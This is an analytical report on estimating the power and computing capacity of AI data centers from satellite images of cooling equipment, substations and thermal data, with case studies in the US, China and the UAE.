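Epoch AI made its worst published error in estimating the capacity of Fairwater, the AI campus Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its analysts mistook large fans beside the first building for cooling towers and applied the tower model, which gave 1.5 GW. They recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to dry coolers.

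Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a closed water loop that Microsoft fills once, during construction. Outside the building, 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, blow air over heat exchangers. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputers, describes the cooling plant as a large building with two "fins."

The permit figures from Omaha show how the error arose. Each tower fan there serves about 7.5 MW, and Fairwater's 6.1-meter fans have 23% more area than Omaha's 5.5-meter ones. If capacity grows in proportion to area, 172 tower fans of Fairwater's size could remove about 1.6 GW, close to the mistaken result. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, or about 2.1 MW per fan, so a dry fan of this size appears to remove about a quarter as much heat as a wet one. The calculation also supports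 the smaller figure for the Omaha towers, because if seven of them could remove 210.5 MW, the same method would have given more than 3 GW at Fairwater.

The 369 MW is also an estimate, based on company statements, regulatory filings and chips rather than the cooling model. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists much lower figures, 72 MW for the hall with the fan array and 42 MW for its neighbor. If the 72 MW were right, each six-meter fan would serve only about 0.4 MW. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which suggests a campus on the scale that Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI's figure is more believable than SynMax's, but neither is a measurement of the building's capacity.

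A mistake like this could make an inspector think that a compliant site had exceeded a limit. Here, checking the estimate against the size of the building caught the mistake. Drone pictures, water permits and company descriptions can also help identify the equipment. Epoch AI used drone images as well as the cooling model for Microsoft's sister site near Atlanta, where it estimated 636 MW of IT power (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*).

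### Buildings with no fans to count

Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. An analyst has to use permits, company statements or the substation instead. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, so this is a substantial gap.

The second hall at Fairwater presents a similar problem because it has cooling units along its sides and no large fan array. It is probably the long, air-cooled building that Lockwood describes as housing storage and ordinary processors. If so, leaving it out would have little effect on an estimate of AI computing but would underestimate the campus's total power.

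The model also cannot detect indoor, water-cooled chillers, but an analyst who finds all the cooling towers outside can estimate the capacity without seeing the chillers.

### How accurate the model is

Epoch AI gives several error figures, and they measure different things.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Range of possible capacities in product specifications | up to 2 times higher or lower than the model |
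| Comparison with known cooling capacity, two cases | near-perfect |
| Comparison with other reference values, such as IT power estimated from chip counts | 77% to 118% of the reference |
| Expected error of an IT power estimate | within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |

The factor of 2 arises because the same machine can remove very different amounts of heat depending on the water and air temperatures and the fan speed, none of which is visible in an ordinary satellite image. With the factor of 1.4, an estimate of 100 MW means there is a four in five chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW.

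These figures rest on little evidence. Cooling capacity is known in only two cases, presumably including Omaha, and many of the other reference values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI also tuned its model, partly on the reference data, after its largest error was initially bigger. The model's good agreement with the same data afterwards is therefore weaker evidence of how accurate it will be at a new site.

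Colossus 2 offers a somewhat better test because SpaceX's filing gave figures for the computers themselves. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated from the cooling equipment that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power. The filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power after applying the factor of 1.14, so the cooling estimate was about 10% too low. It isn't clear whether Epoch AI made the calculation before it saw the filing.

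An estimate this rough is still useful when a claim is far from the truth. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware, January 2026) reported that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice that, the site could have supported no more than 700 MW. But the method could not settle whether a site estimated at 110 MW exceeded a 100 MW limit. For Epoch AI's calculations at Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

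All of these figures describe capacity. A fan looks the same from above whether it is turning quickly or standing still, so a count made on one day can't show how heavily the computers are being used. Operators can also bring in mobile cooling units, and a count that leaves them out would be too low. For a planned expansion at Colossus 2, Epoch AI assumes that such units would make up the difference between about 1,390 MW of permanent cooling and the 1.5 GW the site needs.

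### Orders and truckloads

Chillers and cooling towers are much easier to get than large transformers. Linesight, a construction consultancy, surveyed suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Supply chain* (2026) puts typical lead times for chillers, cooling towers and indoor air handlers at about 20 to 43 weeks worldwide. In the United States and Canada, cooling equipment took about 26 to 40 weeks in early 2026. Lead times there for prefabricated cooling modules rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 from 2025 onward. Linesight finds the market tight but stable, with manufacturers of many types of equipment expanding their factories.

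A buyer who needs chillers on site six months before opening, and who faces a wait of 26 to 40 weeks, must order them 52 to 66 weeks before opening. If construction takes two years from land clearing to opening, the order comes 38 to 52 weeks after clearing begins, so free satellite images would give an earlier warning than the manufacturer's order book. Some buyers order sooner. Linesight reports that shortages of electrical equipment have pushed developers to plan purchases earlier, which takes up factory slots for cooling equipment too.

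SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, with a combined capacity of roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image taken 17 days later and reached the same capacity. Each chiller therefore removes about 1.7 MW of heat, so 100 MW of cooling would need about 60 chillers, or seven towers like those in Omaha. With dry coolers like Fairwater's, 100 MW of IT power would need about 47 of the six-meter fans.

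The number of truckloads does not seem to have been published, but it can be guessed from the size of the machines. A chiller with two rows of 12 fans, each about a meter wide, is at least 12 meters long and fills most of a flatbed trailer, so 60 chillers would take about 60 trucks. A tower with 5.5-meter fans is too wide to travel by road in one piece, so crews assemble it from several loads of parts.

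Sixty trucks add little to the traffic at a large building site. SemiAnalysis dates xAI's purchase of the Colossus 2 warehouse to March 7, 2025. If all 119 chillers arrived in the 24 weeks between the purchase and the count, the average was about five a week. The manufacturer's delivery list would be better evidence than satellite images, since few customers other than data centers order dozens of identical large chillers for one address.

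### How long the units stand on site

Cooling plant appears near the end of construction, usually after the roof. At Shackelford, a Stargate site 20 km from Abilene, builders had framed parts of three buildings and begun the first roof by April 2026, more than eight months after land clearing started. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed the cooling type as unknown in July. A capacity estimate at that stage has to rely on company plans or building size.

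The next table shows how long cooling equipment was in place at several sites before the computers were running. It draws on the sources above and on Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, which covers a Google campus in Iowa.

| Building | Equipment seen | Date seen | Estimated start of operation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 119 chillers | August 22, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 2 months |
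| Council Bluffs, Building 1 | All towers | End of August 2024 | November 19, 2024 | under 3 months |
| Abilene, Building 1 | Chillers in place | June 28, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | 3 months |
| Omaha, Building 2 | Three towers | July 29, 2024 | November 19, 2024 | under 4 months |
| Fairwater, Building 1 | Cooling plant looked complete | September 26, 2025 | April 16, 2026 | over 6 months |
| Omaha, Building 3 | Fans on two towers | October 21, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 8 months |
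| Abilene, Building 3 | Some chillers | September 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | 8 months |

The intervals are minimums, because sharp images are infrequent and the equipment may have arrived weeks before the picture. Most of the opening dates are also estimates. Some of the spread arises because the images show buildings at different stages of installation. Abilene's third building opened eight months after an image first showed chillers there, but only about four months after an image showed the full set. Building 6 still had no chillers on March 24, 2026, and Oracle had delivered it to its customer by September 10, so an observer who waited for cooling equipment had less than six months' warning.

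A finished cooling plant does not prove that a building is running. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI had dated their opening to April 1. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved the date to late May after a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were in operation. Fewer parked cars had been a hint that work inside was still going on. The months between the installation of the last chillers and the first computing are useful to an inspector, who can measure the capacity before the site has been able to use it.

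### Warmer water and liquid-cooled servers

Liquid cooling changes the equipment outside the building as well as inside. Liquid picks up heat from the chips much better than air does, so the water that cools it can be warmer. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* notes that this can save a lot of energy, and that Chinese limits on PUE encourage operators to switch to liquid cooling. If servers can accept water at 40°C, dry coolers can supply it whenever the outdoor air is several degrees cooler than that. The site then needs chillers only in the hottest hours, or not at all. Envision's Galaxy data center in China, for example, has no central chiller plant.

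Operators have good reasons to do without chillers, which NVIDIA describes as reliable in many climates but very energy-intensive. Dry coolers also use little or no water, though Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* cautions that fully dry designs may need more fan or compressor energy during the hottest weather.

A data center that cools with warmer water still needs a cooling plant to release its heat outside. At Fairwater, the fans alone cover about 5,000 m², or about 50 pixels in a free satellite image. Such an image could show a large new structure beside the hall, and a sharper one would show the fans.

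Estimating capacity from those fans becomes harder, however. The heat a dry cooler removes is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the liquid and the air. If the air is at 35°C, the same coils and fans could remove about twice as much heat from liquid at 55°C as from liquid at 45°C, because the difference is 20 degrees instead of 10. An analyst who doesn't know the design temperatures could be wrong by a factor of two even after identifying the equipment correctly.

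More efficient cooling also leaves more of the site's electricity for computing. A facility power of 100 MW supports about 71 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 and about 83 MW, or 17% more, at 1.2. Estimates based on transformers would therefore understate the computing unless they assumed a lower overhead.

Chiller orders would also be less useful. A monitoring body that tracked only the makers of large chillers could miss a site with dry coolers. It would also need information from the makers of fans and heat exchangers, which sell to power stations and factories too.

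## Construction in China: Huawei's Horinger and Envision's Galaxy

Outside analysts have far fewer air permits, utility files and stock market filings to check images against in China than in the United States, so they depend more heavily on the images themselves. Inner Mongolia, a windy region of northern China where many companies are building data centers, has two well-documented examples. At Horinger, a campus of the technology company Huawei, capacity estimates based on the cooling plant, the substation and the backup generators roughly agree. At Galaxy, a campus of the wind-turbine maker Envision, crews turned farmland into a working first phase in 12 to 15 months. Its power and cooling designs also make some of the usual equipment unnecessary or harder to interpret.

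### How Horinger grew

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe a campus with West, South and North zones, on land where villages stood until recently. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Date | Event | IT power in operation | Months since clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
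| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete on the outside, Building 4 nearly so | 0 | 16 |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 20 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 31 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 34 |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 opens | 216 MW | 38 |
| February 17, 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 opens | 351 MW | 52 |

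A building may have started running some weeks before the first image that shows it in operation. The first building took at most 20 months from land clearing to operation, near the low end of the usual 18 to 36 months for a data center. Later buildings took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation, so the project was not especially fast.

Cottier and Bye used several clues to decide which buildings were running. A building had to look finished from the outside, with cooling, generators and car parks in place and no sign of construction. In one image, what appeared to be condensed water vapor hung above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera can record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each one. The ghosts show that the fans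 were turning, but not how much power the computers were using.

Public announcements partly made up for the missing permits. Clearing began after an official ceremony. In September 2026 a local government announced that Building 2 had finished its "completion acceptance filing", and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers. Such announcements help date a project, but officials choose which ones to publish.

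There is less evidence about other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 MW of IT power at another large campus in the region from images, the cooling model and data on chips, without permits or company disclosures. It says the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cooling equipment can help estimate a site's size, but it doesn't identify the customer.

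### From 286 MW to 170 MW

All three zones at Horinger have nearly identical three-story buildings, so an estimate from floor area would have treated them alike, but the cooling equipment on their roofs is very different. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. The equipment on these two buildings had not changed for at least six months. Buildings in the South zone had many more towers and chillers. Powerful AI chips need dense cooling, so the North zone probably doesn't house them, and Cottier and Bye left it out.

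That left two buildings in the West zone and two in the South. Epoch AI's cooling model gave them a combined 286 MW of IT power. The 170 MW that Epoch AI lists as operating is lower for two reasons. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, and Building 2 has not opened yet:

- 286 MW × 0.76 = about 217 MW, which matches the 216 MW forecast for all four buildings apart from rounding.
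- 216 MW − 46 MW for Building 2 = 170 MW.

The occupancy rate is an average for the whole development area, and Huawei's AI halls may be fuller or emptier than that. If every rack in the three open buildings were in use, they would run at about 224 MW. An inspector estimating the most the site could run should use that figure today and 286 MW once Building 2 opens.

### Checking the cooling against the substation and generators

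Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate with estimates based on the substation and the backup generators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports these as 304 MW and 230 MW. Taken at face value, the substation figure is 6% above the cooling estimate and the generator figure is 20% below it.

Xataka doesn't specify whether these figures are for IT power or facility power. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, although Epoch AI gives a range of 1.2 to 1.5.

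| Equipment | Published figure | IT power if the figure is already IT power | IT power if the figure is facility power (÷ 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | 286 MW | 286 MW | not applicable |
| Substation | 304 MW | 304 MW | about 234 MW |
| Backup generators | 230 MW | 230 MW | about 177 MW |

If the figures are for facility power, the estimates agree less closely. Running 286 MW of computers would take about 372 MW in total, more than the substation could supply. Running the 216 MW expected at 76% occupancy would take about 281 MW, which it could supply. The substation's capacity would then support Epoch AI's lower forecast and suggest that the cooling plant has some spare capacity. On either reading, the estimates are within a factor of two of one another, close enough to rule out an error as large as the one at Fairwater.

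Agreement between estimates from different kinds of equipment is valuable because each estimate has different sources of error. The mix-up over the fans at Fairwater, for example, would not have affected a transformer count. Spare transformers make the substation estimate too high, while generators that back up only part of the load make the generator estimate too low. All three methods would agree on a badly wrong answer only if unrelated errors pushed them in the same direction by similar amounts.

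If three methods were each accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, as Epoch AI expects its estimates to be, and their errors were independent, the geometric mean of their results would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.2 in 80% of cases. For 286, 304 and 230 MW, that mean is 271 MW. The real improvement in accuracy is probably smaller, because generators are a poor guide to size at many AI sites.

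The errors are not entirely independent either. The same organization made all three estimates and could have adjusted uncertain assumptions until they agreed. All three also depend on deciding which buildings the equipment serves. If the substation also supplied the North zone, less of its power would be available for AI. Most importantly, a builder sizes the cooling, substation and generators for the same planned load. The agreement between the estimates is therefore good evidence of what Huawei designed the buildings to support, but not of how full they are, because a half-empty data center would have the same equipment outside.

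### The chips inside

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three open buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Satellite images don't show the chips, so they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that four months pass between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. They then used each building's opening date to infer which models were probably inside.

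Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. (This figure is unrelated to the 76% occupancy rate.) The estimated total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a much wider spread than the cooling model's. As a check, the authors calculate that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. This makes the estimate plausible but doesn't prove that the chips are there.

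Sales data have a larger gap elsewhere in China because they omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, roughly a third of its total computing power. An estimate based on domestic sales could be far off for a site that used these chips.

Developers can also build halls faster than chipmakers can fill them. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Chinese chip production can't keep up with construction, because advanced chip factories are running near capacity and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. But Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, write that their data contradict the common picture of the region as full of empty data halls. Both could be true, since the best-connected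 sites could still get chips during a national shortage.

As at Omaha, power doesn't reliably indicate computing capacity when the chips differ. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists the Memphis site at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents, which is twice Horinger's operating power but 3.4 times its computing capacity.

### Galaxy: from farmland to a working data center

Galaxy is in Ulanqab, about 350 km northwest of Beijing. Al Jazeera's open-source investigations unit studied satellite images of the site, and Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* summarizes the results. In July 2025 the images showed fields and a small village. About 15 months later, the first phase was in service and crews were still building the rest. The first phase covers 45 hectares, or about 4,500 pixels in a free satellite image, so the change would have been easy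 to see.

The opening date depends on which event counts as the opening. Envision (2026) announced that it had commissioned the campus on August 6, about 12 or 13 months after the images of farmland. Tan and colleagues, who visited in September, also say the first phase was delivered in August. Lebanon24 reports that customers received it in late October, which gives the 15 months.

Nearly 30,000 workers were employed on 22 data center projects in the surrounding industrial zone, according to a local report cited by Tan and colleagues. With so many workers available, they write, Chinese builders rarely use a fully modular approach, in which factories make most of a data center as ready-to-install units. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* describes about 30 makeshift food stalls beside one cluster of building sites. It also reports that developers began asking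 residents of a nearby village to give up farmland for data centers about two years before the reporters' visit. Local people may therefore know about a project well before a satellite can photograph any change, although a land purchase alone reveals little about the size of the planned building.

### Sorting out Galaxy's capacity

Published figures for Galaxy range from 120 MW to 3 GW. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* gives 2 GW in its title but describes a first phase of 120 MW. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* gives 3 GW for the campus, but Tan and colleagues use that number for all of Envision's planned data centers in Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* has the most detail on the power supply.

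| Figure | What it most likely covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | First phase | Tan and colleagues; Enerdata |
| about 200 MW | First phase, in another account | Lebanon24 |
| 240 MW | Expected load of the first two phases | Tom's Hardware |
| 420 MW | Wind farms that supply the campus | Tom's Hardware |
| 800 MW | IT power of all four phases, due by the end of 2027 | Tan and colleagues |
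| over 2 GW | Envision's long-term plan for the campus | Envision |
| 3 GW | Envision's plans across Inner Mongolia | Tan and colleagues |

The figures of 120 and 200 MW are hard to reconcile. If 120 MW were the IT power and 200 MW the facility power, the ratio would be 1.67, which is very high for a site without central chillers. The 120 MW figure has better support because it fits the expected load of 240 MW for two phases and because Tan and colleagues visited the site.

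The 2 GW and 800 MW figures may describe different stages of the project. Envision says the completed facility will support up to a million AI accelerators. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger work out to about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, a million chips would need about 1,500 MW, or close to 2 GW with cooling and other overhead. The 800 MW now under construction would power only about 530,000. The million figure therefore refers to the long-term plan, unless the accelerators use much less power than Huawei's present chips. The figures that matter for verification are the 120 MW in service and the 800 MW under construction.

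### Wind farms, batteries and a power line

Envision is building its own wind farms and a dedicated power line for Galaxy. According to Tom's Hardware, the wind farms are about 80 km apart and should supply more than 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. Wind turbines in Ulanqab average about 35 to 40% of their maximum output, so 420 MW of turbines would produce 147 to 168 MW on average. That is 61 to 70% of a 240 MW load, consistent with the company's target.

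The wind farms and the line add large, long-lasting signs of construction. An analyst can follow a new line from a wind farm to the campus, as at Hyperion. But the turbines' capacity is a poor measure of the load they supply. Taking their 420 MW as the demand of the first two phases would overestimate it by 75%. Wind farms are also so common in Inner Mongolia that another one would not suggest a data center. In Chifeng, the size of the power system is almost no guide to the computing there, because Envision runs a small pilot data center on a 2 GW off-grid wind, solar and storage system whose main customer is an ammonia plant.

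A private power supply can also make utility records less informative, since the public grid may deliver only part of a site's electricity. Galaxy should still appear in those records, because about a third of the power for its first two phases has to come from outside its private supply.

The batteries can supply power for four hours when the wind drops. An analyst could photograph them, since they are outdoors, but they make backup power harder to estimate. They may replace some diesel generators, in which case counting generators, which helped at Horinger, would understate the backup power at Galaxy. Counting battery containers as well wouldn't solve this, because much of their capacity is there to balance the wind power.

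Supply-chain intelligence is weaker for Envision because the company makes so much of its own equipment. It builds the wind turbines and batteries, integrates the power modules and helped design the prefabricated substation. Orders within the company leave fewer records with outside suppliers, and some deliveries hardly use a public road because its blade factory is across the road from the campus. China's large transformer industry similarly weakens supply-chain intelligence at the national level.

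### New transformers and a shared water loop

In one 5 MW hall, Envision has installed solid-state transformers, which use power electronics to convert 10,000-volt alternating current directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. They replace the smaller transformers, uninterruptible power supply and rectifiers that would normally sit between the 10,000-volt supply and the racks. The equipment takes up less space, so an analyst has less to count near the building.

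The effect on verification is small so far because the hall accounts for about 4% of the first phase. Envision plans to use the design more widely in later phases, but the campus will still need a substation.

The cooling design has a bigger effect, because it means an analyst can't apply the chiller model to Galaxy. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers there share one water loop, and the campus has no central chiller plant. Tan and colleagues report that this design is common in Inner Mongolia and has worked at large scale in northern China for years. Most American data centers keep a chiller plant for their air-cooled equipment.

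Based on the figures from Omaha and Fairwater, removing the heat from 120 MW of computers would take at least 16 large cooling-tower fans or about 57 large dry-cooler fans. The fans would be visible in a sharp image in either case. But an estimate based on them would also depend on the water temperature, which an outsider is unlikely to know, so comparing the fans with the substation is even more useful at a site like Galaxy than at Horinger.

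### Less time and fewer pictures

Land clearing at Hyperion began about 36 months before the planned opening, compared with 12 to 15 months at most at Galaxy. A satellite with free images that passes every five days would photograph Hyperion about 220 times in that time and Galaxy 75 to 90 times. Even if clouds spoiled half of the pictures, an analyst would have had about 40 chances to notice Galaxy. The shorter schedule is a bigger problem for analysts who need sharp images to identify equipment. Epoch AI had seven such images of Horinger, and its timeline has no entry for almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026. A gap that long at Galaxy could have covered most of the construction.

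A treaty body would also have less time to act. If it took two months to confirm a new site and six to negotiate an inspection, it would have four to seven months left at Galaxy and more than two years at Hyperion.

The difference between the two countries is smaller for complete campuses. Galaxy's 800 MW of IT power would correspond to roughly 1 GW of facility power, and Envision expects to finish about two and a half years after images showed the site as farmland. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for American sites to reach 1 GW. Horinger was slower than Galaxy, and xAI took much less time than either to get Colossus running because it reused a factory. Inspectors should probably plan for the fastest projects in any country rather than assume that Chinese sites are always built faster than American ones.

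The order of work can give back some warning time. At the VNET campus, Epoch AI saw that one building had all its chillers in place before its roof was finished, and used the pace of earlier buildings to predict that it would open by the end of 2026. Later buildings on a known campus are generally easier to forecast. At Horinger, Epoch AI could see Building 6 under construction 18 months before its expected opening.

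The detailed records from Horinger and Galaxy are good evidence that outsiders can measure a known Chinese campus, but they don't show how often a search would find one that nobody had mentioned. Both campuses are large, and both were publicized during construction. Envision (2026) promoted Galaxy in June, two months before commissioning it. Epoch AI (2026) finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then studies them in satellite images. It cautions that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Even unannounced plans in Ulanqab have left public clues. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes a job advertisement for a data center engineer there, which led analysts to suspect that the AI company DeepSeek was planning a site.

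## Building compared with running: the Ajman site and heat images

Satellites can track the construction of a campus like Horinger or Galaxy, but that alone doesn't make construction easier to detect than operation. The Federation of American Scientists compared eight dated images of a construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. Some of the best evidence of operation comes from heat images, which can show that a cooling plant has started working. But the record of these images is short, and at a data center in New Jersey they conflict with other evidence.

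### Ajman from May 2024 to November 2025

Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centers in the Middle East, announced the Ajman project on October 15, 2024. The company planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in total, on 100,000 m². That area covers about 1,000 pixels in a free satellite image.

| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards with storage units and vehicles | Nothing yet |
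| October 14 and 15, 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground | Ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025, completion within 15 months |
| November 16, 2024 | The strip is the start of a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | |
| April 21, 2025 | No image | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due in December 2026 |
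| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, on a dark foundation layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | A thin metal framework near completion, except at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | Significant progress on the roof | |

The claim to have broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the disturbed ground, even at 10 meters per pixel. The yards in the May image are an earlier but ambiguous sign, because there was a housing development to the east and a power station to the northwest, and nobody had yet announced a data center there.

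Khazna's April 2025 claim that the steelwork was finished was wrong on the ordinary meaning of the words. The Federation points out that large parts of the foundations were missing 18 days before the press release, so the steel above them could not have been finished. Later images show crews still working on the base in late May and the framework only nearing completion in August, which means Khazna announced the milestone at least four months early. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", and the images can't show whether it was being optimistic or misleading.

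The same press release gave a new opening date of December 2026, which is more believable. Khazna had first promised operation by September 2025, but the building still had no roof at that point. The new date is 15 months later and falls 26 months after the groundbreaking, within the usual range of 18 to 30 months.

If Khazna met its revised date, the images would have given about 26 months of warning, counting from the disturbed ground in October 2024. But the analysts already knew where to look, as they did with Horinger and Galaxy.

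### Late projects in the United States

Some American builders have also claimed more progress than images show. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) examines a campus in Amarillo, Texas, where the developer Fermi America had planned to finish its first million square feet by April 2026. The company said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete, but satellite images showed cleared land and no buildings. The site looked much the same in April as it had in February.

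In mid-April 2026, Rosner-Uddin, Muir and colleagues reported in the Financial Times on a much larger set of projects. According to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), which summarizes the article, nearly 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. More than 60% of those due in 2027 had not started construction. The figures came from SynMax. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) explains that the company looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews.

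Shackelford was one of the main examples. Images from early April showed six cleared plots for ten planned buildings, and SynMax saw construction on only one of them. The company estimated that the first building might be ready in December 2026, though comparable projects suggested late 2027. OpenAI and Oracle replied that the work was on schedule. Epoch AI's record for the same month shows three buildings partly framed, so the two trackers either used images from different days or disagreed about what counts as construction.

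The 40% is a forecast, and it depends heavily on the dates SynMax used for comparison. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) measures delay against the opening date in a firm's guidance to investors or in a commercial database, IIR Energy. A project can therefore count as late because its original date was unrealistic. SynMax also found several projects running ahead of public expectations.

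SynMax's forecasts for individual buildings also have wide margins. In June 2026 its model put the feasible opening dates for a hall in Vineland, New Jersey, between July 4, 2025, and June 11, 2027. In March 2026 the company had put the earliest date at December 24, 2025. For a hall in Afton, Texas, the model estimated an opening in early October 2026, but the owner reported it open in early July. That error is about as large as the delay SynMax was trying to identify, although the company notes that Afton was a conversion and its model assumes an average build.

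SynMax's figure is easy to confuse with a separate claim from the research firm Sightline Climate that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's finding that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) object that such counts include speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. Their own forecast for North American sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset. Their objection probably applies in part to SynMax's 40% figure, which also comes from comparing construction with published dates.

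For verification, satellite images are more useful for ruling out an early opening than for predicting when a site will open. If the site is still bare ground, the data center can't be running, even if its owner has announced that it is. SynMax also found that half of the projects originally promised for the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, at least 15 months before the promised quarter. An observer who saw the clearing could have estimated how soon the site could open, with a large margin of error.

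### What optical images show of a finished site

A finished site changes little in ordinary satellite images. SynMax treats a project as complete when it sees no large physical change for four weeks after most of the construction is done (*Beyond Completion*, 2025).

As with the third and fourth buildings at Abilene, Epoch AI could not confirm that any of the last four was operating, although their roofs were finished. SynMax's *The Unseen Progress* (2025) looked at a Google campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, where two halls appeared complete. Their parking lots were unfinished and not fully occupied, so the company concluded that the halls were probably not yet fully energized. This is a reasonable guess, but a data center needs few staff and can run before its parking lot is finished.

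### Heat images from SatVu

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal camera records this radiation, so it can tell a working cooling unit from an idle one of the same design. It also works at night, but thick cloud blocks its view.

Sharp thermal images from space are rare. Landsat, a US government program with free images, has thermal pixels about 100 meters across, so one of the Abilene buildings would cover fewer than five of them. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, and the same building would cover more than 3,600 of those. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive said of the public programs, "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." A single air-cooled chiller is about three pixels long and less than one wide in SatVu's images,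 so an analyst could see the heat from a row of chillers but would struggle to count them.

SatVu appears to have published an image of only one named data center, a bitcoin mining site in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu (2025), the image shows heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were active. The image was at least two years old when the company released it in December 2025, though the company described it as near-real-time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the satellite HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as June to December 2023.

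A single image can't show when a site started operating. To demonstrate that it can detect this, SatVu would need images of the same building before and after its cooling came on, and a reliable opening date. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises that the company can detect the start of operations, often days or weeks before an announcement, but it is marketing material and has no test results.

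There seems to be no published independent test of SatVu's images at any data center. The Federation of American Scientists expects 3.5-meter thermal images to show useful detail, but leaves the work to future research. A fair test would give an outside analyst images of several sites and compare the results with metered electricity use.

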